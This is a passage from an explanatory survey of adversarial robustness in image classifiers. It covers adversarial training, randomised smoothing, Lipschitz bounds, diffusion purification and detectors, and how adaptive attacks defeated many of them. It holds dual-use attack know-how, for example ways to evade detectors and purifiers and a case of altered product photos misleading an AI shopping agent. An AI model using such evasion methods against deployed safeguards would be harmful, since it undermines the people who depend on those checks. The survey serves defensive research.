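L2 training did better on unseen attacks, with a best score of 50.7, compared with 14.0 for an undefended model. Training on L2 and L∞ together took twice the computing power and reached 50.9.

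In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues released a rewritten version under the same title, which used eight main attacks on full ImageNet and scored models by plain accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard network, averaged 1.6% against these attacks with ordinary training, 10.0% with L∞ training and 13.9% with L2 training. Hardening also cut its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to about 55%. The L∞-trained version scored 23.9% against an attack that overlays wood-grain rings, but only 0.7% against one that overlays coloured polygons.

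Some models with no adversarial training did better than either hardened ResNet-50. DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, averaged about 27%. Another large network scored 19.2% on the unseen attacks and 0.0% against ordinary L∞ noise. These networks are bigger and newer than ResNet-50, so the comparison isn't a fair test of adversarial training, but it does show that a model's L∞ score is a poor guide to its performance against other attacks.

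Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to choose a perturbation type broad enough to contain most of the others. They limited how different the perturbed image could look from the original, which they estimated by running both images through a neural network and measuring the distance between its internal activations. They checked this measure against about 14,000 judgements from online workers, who saw two images for a second each and said whether they were the same. Across the attacks they tested, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with those judgements.

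They then ran ordinary adversarial training with this limit in place of L∞ or L2. An undefended model classified 89.1% of clean ImageNet-100 images correctly, but 2.4% under the recolouring attack and 0% under every other attack. The table gives the hardened models' accuracy in percent on the same images. "Any of five" means the attacker may use whichever of the five preceding attacks works on each image.

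| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Any of five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The perceptual model never saw any of the five attacks in training, yet it scored 32.5% when the attacker could choose freely among them, compared with 12.3% for the L2 model and 0.5% for the L∞ model. This is probably the best evidence that adversarial training can carry over to new perturbation types. But the model scored only 2.4% against the strongest attack of the type it was trained on (last column). Training used a faster, weaker version of that attack, so a capable attacker who adopts the defender's measure of similarity still succeeds almost every time. Visible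 changes such as stickers also fall outside the limit.

The advantage of perceptual training looks smaller in other tests. On CIFAR-10, one version scored 21.9% when the attacker could choose among four attacks. Training directly on all four scored 21.4% and took about four times as long. Another version of perceptual training reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.6%. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual training on a hundred-category version of their benchmark, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best L∞ or L2 model.

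Recent work hasn't closed the gap. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten hardened models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found an average gap of 23.5 points when it took the worst result across several distance measures. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a study of models that spot faked images, found that training on a wider mix of attacks helped against unseen ones, and that adding an attack designed for deepfakes was especially useful. But the benefit depended heavily on how closely the training data matched the test data, and an operator can't control what people upload.

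### How good are the best models now?

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in April 2026 was one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. It has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks it first. The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is for a modified version of the same model, whose robust accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification.

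Progress has been slowing. The leaderboard's best robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for the Mądry model to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, and then stopped rising. Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, researchers commonly use half the limit, 4/255. One of the stronger hardened models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested in 2023 had 76.1% clean accuracy and 58.0% under PGD at that limit.

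Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would solve CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of artificial images, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from model size, data size and image quality. Using the formula, they found that earlier record-holding models had been too large for their training data. A model with less than a third of the parameters then beat the previous record by about a point with the same training budget.

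The formula predicts that robust accuracy will eventually level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is about a billion times what their best model needed and would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. The details of a forecast that far beyond the data are unreliable, and a better training method could change it, but simply scaling up today's method looks hopeless.

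To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, they examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label these images, and judged 727 invalid because the altered picture no longer clearly showed the thing on its label. Some had become a blur, and in others the attack had turned one recognisable animal into another. If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, they would average about 90% on the whole set, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people is a very small sample, but the finding suggests that a change within the 8/255 limit isn't always small on such tiny pictures.

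### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Hardened models usually do worse on ordinary inputs, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable or a shortcoming of current methods. Tsipras and others designed the problem with one strong and many weak features to argue that it can be unavoidable. In the version above, a model that uses the weak features gets at least 97.7% of clean inputs right. Under L∞ noise those features indicate the wrong class, so a robust model has to ignore them and gets only 90% right. On this view, ordinary models are accurate partly because they use faint patterns that an attacker can reverse.

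Experiments on real images mostly agree, such as Bunzel's average gap of 7.6 points between models of similar architecture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an add-on that raised one network's robust accuracy by almost five points. That network also lost a little clean accuracy, which the paper treats as normal.

On the leaderboard, however, robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points between the Mądry model and the current leader, and clean accuracy also rose, from 87.14% to 93.68%. Larger networks and hundreds of millions of artificial training images improved both. Kaufmann and colleagues saw smaller gains when they combined L∞ training with PixMix, which mixes extra material into training images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.3% to 87.1%, and accuracy on unseen attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.4%.

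Developers can also combine an ordinary model with a hardened one. One such pair on RobustBench has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The leaderboard's ordinary model has slightly lower clean accuracy, 94.78%, but it is old, and the best ordinary models now exceed 99%.

Both sides can be right because they are making different claims. For a given network and set of training images, training for more robustness generally lowers accuracy on clean images. But that loss has shrunk considerably since 2017, and the proof for the toy problem doesn't establish how small it can get on photographs.

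Some of what remains may come from the size limit itself. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images. If so, training sometimes teaches the model to label a clear picture of one animal as another, which probably harms its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

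## Can a model be hardened without choosing an attack in advance?

Adversarial training needs an attack to train on and protects mostly against that type of attack. Other passive defences use no attack examples. Some average the model's answers over random noise or limit how fast its output can change as the input changes, and the protection they give can be proved mathematically. Others clean every input with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data, and only testing can show how well they work.

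### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g makes many noisy copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most common label. It makes each copy by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much protection this gives. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image can alter g's answer if its L2 size is below

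R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and f gives the same answers in the overlap as before. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, a shift of 0.5 only lowers the share of "cat" votes from 99% to about 91%, and it takes a shift of 1.16 to reach 50%, where the winning class can change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

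The proof assumes nothing about f, so it works for a network of any size or design. In 2019, exact methods for checking a network's robustness could handle only about 100,000 activations, far too few for ImageNet. But the developer has to train f on noisy images, or f will label the copies badly.

### What the certificate costs and covers

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the provable radius is a little under 4σ.

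Giving an answer without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can still make the system abstain with a change smaller than R, by bringing the vote close enough.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a proven radius at least that large. The table gives ImageNet results with the best σ for each radius.

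| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures are lower bounds, so no attack algorithm can reduce them as long as the change stays within the radius.

The radii are small, however. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size contains about 150,000 numbers, and changing each by one brightness step gives an L2 distance of 1.5, which is outside the radius of 1.16 in the example. Adding a white sticker of ten by ten pixels to a black background gives a distance of about 17. The certificate does not cover such a sticker, or a rotation that changes the image by a distance of more than R.

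Researchers have extended smoothing to other perturbation types, though each version covers only the type it was designed for. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) mentions versions for other distance measures and for geometric transformations, and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) aims to guarantee robustness to changes in an image's meaningful content.

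### Limiting the model's sensitivity

A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a model's scores can change. A score has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than K × d. If the top label's score exceeds the runner-up's by a margin m, no input change smaller than m/(2K) can reverse their order, because at worst one score falls by K × d and the other rises by K × d. With a margin of 3 and K = 1, this certified radius is 1.5. Calculating it takes one run of the model and no random sampling.

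It is hard to find a K that is both valid and small. The simplest method multiplies the constants of all the layers, so a network of 20 layers that can each double a difference gets a K of about a million. Its certified radius is then practically zero, even if the network is actually much less sensitive. Cohen and colleagues called such bounds "very loose" for networks with enough capacity for hard tasks. Developers can instead build each layer so that it cannot amplify differences, but this restricts what the network can learn.

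Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. Whatever f is, the quantity Φ⁻¹(p_A) for the smoothed classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The constant is 2 in the example above, so the input must move at least 1.16, the same radius as before, to bring the quantity down from 2.33 to 0, where "cat" has half the votes.

*LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz-constrained networks up to billions of parameters, so size is no longer the obstacle it was in 2019. It also argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because it can certify an image that is not robust, though typically less than 0.1% of the time. That risk is probably minor compared with the risk that the attacker makes a change outside the certified set, which neither method covers.

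### Distillation and hidden gradients

Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's confidence scores, also aimed to make a model less sensitive. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the improvement to the gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰.

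A tiny gradient is much weaker protection than a Lipschitz constraint, which limits the slope everywhere. Where the gradient is tiny at one point, the output can still change sharply a short distance away, just as a staircase is flat almost everywhere but still climbs. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later devised attacks that succeeded against distillation, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, which also notes that distillation can be regarded as a form of gradient masking.

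Many later defences had the same flaw. In the study of nine ICLR defences mentioned earlier, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients:

- It includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding.
- It makes random choices, so that a gradient measured once is misleading.
- It runs the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

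Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on such effects and partially defeated the seventh, while staying within the limits that each defence's inventors had set. Without the adversarial training that some inventors had added, the six had between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

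Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs for testers. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step one, and raising the size limit should raise the attack's success rate. With no limit, an attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. If it fails, the cause is something other than the model's robustness.

Two of the seven defences cleaned images with a generative model. One kept 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other kept 55% on handwritten digits and was the only one of the seven to be just partially defeated. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the principle behind it offered no protection and that flaws in its generative model had hindered their attack.

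### Adding noise and taking it away

Purification became more popular with diffusion models, the generative models behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a purifier from one and called it DiffPure. It treats every image in the same way:

1. Blend the image x with random noise: x′ = √α · x + √(1−α) · noise.
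2. Remove the noise step by step with the diffusion model.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, with the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90. The image keeps about 95% of its contrast and gains noise of roughly 40 brightness steps, about five times the usual perturbation limit of eight. Nie and colleagues proved that the statistical difference between clean and attacked images shrinks as the noise grows. But too much noise wipes out the object, so the amount has to be a compromise.

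In its first results, DiffPure scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ordinary classifier, while the best adversarially trained model of the same size, trained without extra data, scored 65.24%. Its lead was larger in a separate test that included attacks the comparison model had not been trained on. That model, trained on L∞ noise, scored 49.0% under L∞ noise, 19.2% under L2 noise and 4.8% when the attacker warped the image. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same three attacks, and beat the perceptual training of Laidlaw and colleagues on all of them.

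DiffPure needs no attack examples, but the best amount of noise to add still depends on the attack. On a scale where 1 is pure noise, the best setting was 0.15 against warping and 0.075 to 0.1 against the two kinds of noise attack. Lee and Kim (2023) point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that developers generally cannot tune such settings properly without adversarial examples.

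### Why the results shrank

A tester who attacks DiffPure with full knowledge of it has to trace the gradient back through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a mathematical shortcut that saves memory, but later work showed that it gave the attack poor gradients. With better gradients, Lee and Kim reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%. A similar purifier fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and one that used no diffusion model fell from 47.18% to 0%. *ADBM* (2024) used its own attack and reported 45.83% for DiffPure.

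In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the gradient code of earlier tests and objected to how those tests counted success. Purification is random, so the same image can come out differently each time, but most testers had purified the final adversarial example only once. A spammer can send the same message again, so Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times and counted the attack as successful if any result fooled the classifier. They also tested a safer version of the defence, which takes a vote over the ten results to choose the label.

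| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, vote of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten must be right | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes, majority vote | 3.13% |

The tests used different samples of images and sometimes different classifiers, so small gaps between rows mean little. The attack in the last row also has a different threat model. It changes neighbouring pixels together and limits how different the image looks, so individual pixels may change by more than 8/255. An adversarially trained classifier did no better under this attack, scoring 0.78%.

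Kassis and colleagues argue that purification fails because the purifier is itself a neural network, so an attacker can steer it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the remaining robustness to randomness. An experiment by Nie and colleagues supports this. When they used the same diffusion model with a method that removes noise without further random choices, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers rarely restore the original input and more often make the perturbation smoother and steadier.

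### Purification in 2025 and 2026

New purifiers still get high scores. MimicDiffusion, for example, was reported to have 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had computed its gradients incorrectly. With correct gradients, robust accuracy was 25.78% when a majority vote over several purified copies decided each image's label, and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure.

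*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) introduced a purifier that repeatedly adjusts the image using a diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. On CIFAR-10, it scored 88.27% under an attack that approximated the gradient and 71.09% under a stricter test that followed the whole process. A second version is attack-specific because it also uses a model of perturbations learned from adversarial examples. It scored 87.50% in the stricter test and 90.10% under a smooth-change attack of the kind Kassis and colleagues used, which reduced DiffPure to 0%, although that test covered only 64 images at a time. Even 71.09% would be close to the best adversarially trained model, but the record of earlier purifiers is a good reason to wait for other researchers to attack *TARO* before relying on these scores.

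Purification may be more useful against attackers who don't know about it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on an AI agent that looks at a shop's web page and picks one of five products. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, and altered the photo of a wrong product, visibly if necessary. With purification, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 attacked pages. With simple processing such as JPEG compression or added noise, it chose correctly on at most 40.0%, at settings that reduced accuracy on unattacked pages no more than purification did.

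Lin and colleagues also found that a purifier designed for small photographs can reduce accuracy on other kinds of images. Shrinking each image to 256 by 256 pixels, as many diffusion purifiers do, lowered the model's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. The drop was 4.0 points when the same purifier worked on the full-size image in tiles. It took about a second to purify a shop page once, while a version with 200 denoising steps took 46 seconds.

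An attacker who knows about the defence may succeed much more often. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker accounted for the compression.

### A test case in network security

Some intrusion detection systems use a classifier to spot malicious network traffic, and an attacker may alter the traffic slightly to get past it. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) placed a diffusion purifier in front of such a classifier. Without the purifier, the classifier was right on 86% of ordinary test records but only 2% of attacked ones. With the purifier adding the best amount of noise, the figures were 80% and 78%.

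The huge improvement was measured against one-step FGSM, which targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier. Merzouk and colleagues also chose the noise level that gave the best accuracy on those adversarial examples. They found that the best level depends on the size of the perturbation, which a real defender would have to guess. The purifier also lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by six points, a serious loss for a system that processes every connection. A 2026 survey, *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, still calls purification "a potential direction" for this field.

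*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to the same problem. Its smoothed classifier resisted attacks transferred from another model up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. Part of that gap arises because the attack test, unlike the certified figure, left out inputs that the classifier already got wrong.

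The lower, certified figure is more useful to an operator facing an unknown attacker. With a certificate from smoothing or a Lipschitz constraint, the operator only has to judge whether real attackers will stay within the stated distance. The 78% for purification has no guarantee and applies to one weak attack, so the operator would have to test the purifier again against each stronger one, as testers had to do with distillation and DiffPure.

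## How do detectors spot a single adversarial input?

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and decides whether to trust each input. When it flags one, the system can refuse to answer, fall back on a safe mode or call a person. Some detectors learn what attacks look like from examples. Others learn only what normal inputs look like, or check whether the classifier's answer stays the same when the input is slightly simplified. All of these detectors judge each input separately, without looking for patterns across a user's queries.

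### Learning from attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector takes that layer's activations (the numbers it passes to the next layer) and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. They froze the classifier, made an adversarial copy of each of 45,000 images with changes a person could not see, and trained the detector to tell copies from originals. Half the test images were adversarial, so guessing would have scored 50%. The detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

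Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a digit classifier an extra label that means "adversarial". They trained it on examples from one attack, either FGSM, which changes every pixel a little, or JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot. The classifier caught 96.6% of moderate-strength FGSM examples after training on JSMA, but only 9.63% of JSMA examples after training on FGSM.

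Metzen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. A detector trained on FGSM scored 89% against FGSM but only 61% against one version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier err. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool scored at least 81% against all five attacks in the test. A developer may therefore not need examples of every attack but should train on the strongest one available, although a later attack may be stronger.

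Metzen and colleagues also tried attacking the classifier and the detector together. This cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, while the detector did little better than guessing. They then applied adversarial training to the detector, retraining it on this attack with new examples for every batch, and its score rose above 70%.

### Feature squeezing, step by step

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, looked for inconsistency instead. Their idea was that simplifying a normal image barely changes the classifier's answer, while simplifying an adversarial one often does. For CIFAR-10, their system works as follows:

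1. Run the classifier on the image and record the probability it gives each label.
2. Make three simplified copies. One has 32 brightness levels per colour instead of 256, one replaces each pixel with the median of a two-by-two block, and one averages similar patches from different parts of the image.
3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up how far the probability of every label has moved. The total lies between 0 and 2.
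5. Flag the image if the largest of the three totals exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, but gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.7, so the total change is 1.4. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the system flags the image. If smoothing had changed the probabilities only to 80% and 20%, the total would be 0.2 and the image would pass.

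Different simplifications remove different attacks. If every pixel of a digit is rounded to black or white, brightening a black pixel by 0.3 has no effect, because it still rounds to black. Smoothing usually removes a few drastically changed pixels, which rounding does not.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. It caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. Detection varied by attack, and on CIFAR-10 the system caught only 21% of examples from FGSM, the oldest and simplest of the eleven. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's changes are too large for squeezing to remove.

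Like the tuned detector of Wei and colleagues, feature squeezing has an attack-agnostic mechanism, but its published version was tuned on attacks. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only normal images, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. However, they tried several combinations of simplifications and kept the one that caught the most attacks.

Results against informed attackers are disputed. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, produced adversarial examples that the classifier labelled the same way before and after squeezing, and concluded that the defence was ineffective. Their attack succeeded 100% of the time against one configuration. Xu and colleagues ran the same attack on their own digit classifier, with a much stricter threshold, and it succeeded 68% of the time. Many of the resulting images looked odd, so they trimmed the changes to at most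 0.3 per pixel, and success fell to 1%.

That 1% probably makes the detector look better than it is, because trimming a finished adversarial example to fit the limit is a much weaker test than searching for one within the limit from the start. Xu and colleagues also ran this test only on digits, where detectors tend to do unusually well.

### Measuring distance from normal

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained autoencoders only on normal images, so the networks rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately. MagNet flags an image if the rebuilt version differs from it by more than a threshold, which the developer sets by choosing an acceptable false positive rate on normal images. On CIFAR-10, it also compares the classifier's predictions for the original and rebuilt images, much as feature squeezing does. If an image passes, the classifier receives the rebuilt version, so MagNet combines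 an active detector with passive purification.

MagNet was more than 99% accurate on digits against nine of ten attacks when the attacker did not know about it. Meng and Chen conceded that an attacker with full knowledge of it could beat it every time. To counter this, they trained many autoencoders and picked one at random. They reported that this raised accuracy from 0% to 80% against an attacker who knew the design but not the exact parameters.

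Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested that claim with autoencoders they trained themselves. Their adversarial examples beat MagNet 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet raised the average L2 change they needed from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is also less effective against changes limited by L1 distance, even when the attacker doesn't know MagNet is in use.

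Other detectors compare the classifier's activations for an input with its activations for training images. One, by Reuben Feinman and others, uses the last hidden layer and flags the input if few training images with the predicted label have similar activations. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance measure how far the activations are from the average for the predicted label. They scale each difference by how much that activation normally varies, so the same difference counts for more in an activation that usually varies little.

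Some developers have used attacked inputs to tune distance-based detectors, which makes those detectors attack-specific. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a less obvious case, a detector for models that handle both images and text. Its developers used clean images to set its threshold, with a target false positive rate of 2%. But they used adversarial examples to select the internal features it uses, so it is also attack-specific by the definition used here.

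### The 2017 test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers, including those of Metzen, Grosse and Feinman. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and considered three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
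- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the parameters.

Carlini and Wagner set no fixed limit on the size of the attacker's change. They measured how large a change the attacker needed and compared it with the change needed to attack the same classifier without a detector. The table shows five of the ten detectors.

| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
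|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse) | Caught 98.5% on digits. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant flagging 40% of normal images. | Always evaded on digits, with changes 10% larger |
| Network on a middle layer (Metzen) | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Defeated, with changes 34% larger |
| Activation distance (Feinman) | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on digits, with changes 86% larger |
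| Random dropout (Feinman) | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, with changes 80% larger on digits and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring (Li) | Undid 80% of basic attacks | Evaded, with no larger changes |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even when the attacker was unaware of them. The inventors had often tested them on weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector, for instance, caught 99% of examples from two such attacks, FGSM and JSMA. Against attackers with perfect knowledge, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

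Keeping a detector's parameters secret gave little protection, because attackers without them did nearly as well as attackers with perfect knowledge. Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half and trained one copy of Grosse's defence on each half. Adversarial examples made using one copy fooled the other 98% of the time.

The dropout detector performed best, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one "not completely broken". It runs the classifier many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flags the input if the outputs vary too much. The detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first attack, so they redesigned the attack and evaded it. Even the larger changes to CIFAR-10 images were too faint for a person to see.

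One detector appeared to work for the wrong reason. It relied on adversarial digits differing from real ones in certain statistical components of the image. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the image border. Real digits in the dataset have almost perfectly black edges, and the attacks had brightened them slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the edges alone. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10, where photographs have no such border.

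Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had found a property that inherently separates adversarial examples from normal inputs. They tested only ten detectors, but their conclusion fits with a later proof that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. It also fits with a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues defeated newer detectors that had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

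### Detectors in 2026

Researchers now more often test detectors against attackers who know about the detector. *GeoDetect* (2026) uses distances between the internal representations of images in models that link pictures with text, and its tests include attacks that take those distances into account. *USAD* (2026) compares a batch of inputs with a batch of normal ones, and tests this method against an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD alone, reports strong results on four other attacks, and adds a test in which the attacker accounts for the detector. The three main test settings for the sparse-autoencoder detector vary the images and the attack method, but the attacker doesn't target the detector in any of them.

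Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, report unusually clear figures for how well a detector works under adaptive attack. They add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it to give the correct label to examples that both fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier. After training, the system flags an input when the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label.

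They attacked this detector and four others, targeting each one directly. All the attacks in the table stayed within the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The count includes only examples that fooled the classifier.

| Detector | Attacks that got past it |
|---|---|
| Verifier trained on attacks | 57.2% |
| Trained detector using activations | 98.0% |
| Energy, a score from all the classifier's raw outputs | 99.3% |
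| Classifier's confidence in its top label | 99.4% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% |

The verifier is clearly the best of these detectors, but it still missed more than half the attacks while flagging about 5.5% of normal images. At a threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 21.5% of attacks. Nearly all its advantage came from adaptive training. In one comparison, 99.8% of attacks got through without that training.

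The verifier performed equally well against two L∞ attacks not used in training, but 95.6% of L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 evaded it. The L2 attacks had a perturbation limit of 3.0, six times the usual one, which somewhat exaggerates the gap. Still, adversarially trained classifiers show the same pattern.

Detectors that use activations also have to be updated when the classifier changes, because a new network represents images differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing attack-trained detector to a new classifier. Under four attacks that accounted for the detector, the adapted detector did better overall than one trained from scratch, although the latter remained competitive when very little data was available.

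### What happens when attacks are rare

Detection studies usually test on equal numbers of normal and adversarial inputs. Real traffic is mostly normal, so a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would flag 95 attacks and 9,999 normal inputs, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real attacks.

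- Real attacks flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- Harmless inputs flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Total alarms: 10,094

Attacks triggered only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%. If attacks and harmless inputs were equally common, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the first, harmless inputs far outnumber attacks.

Lowering the false positive rate helps a great deal if the detector can go on catching 95% of attacks.

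| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

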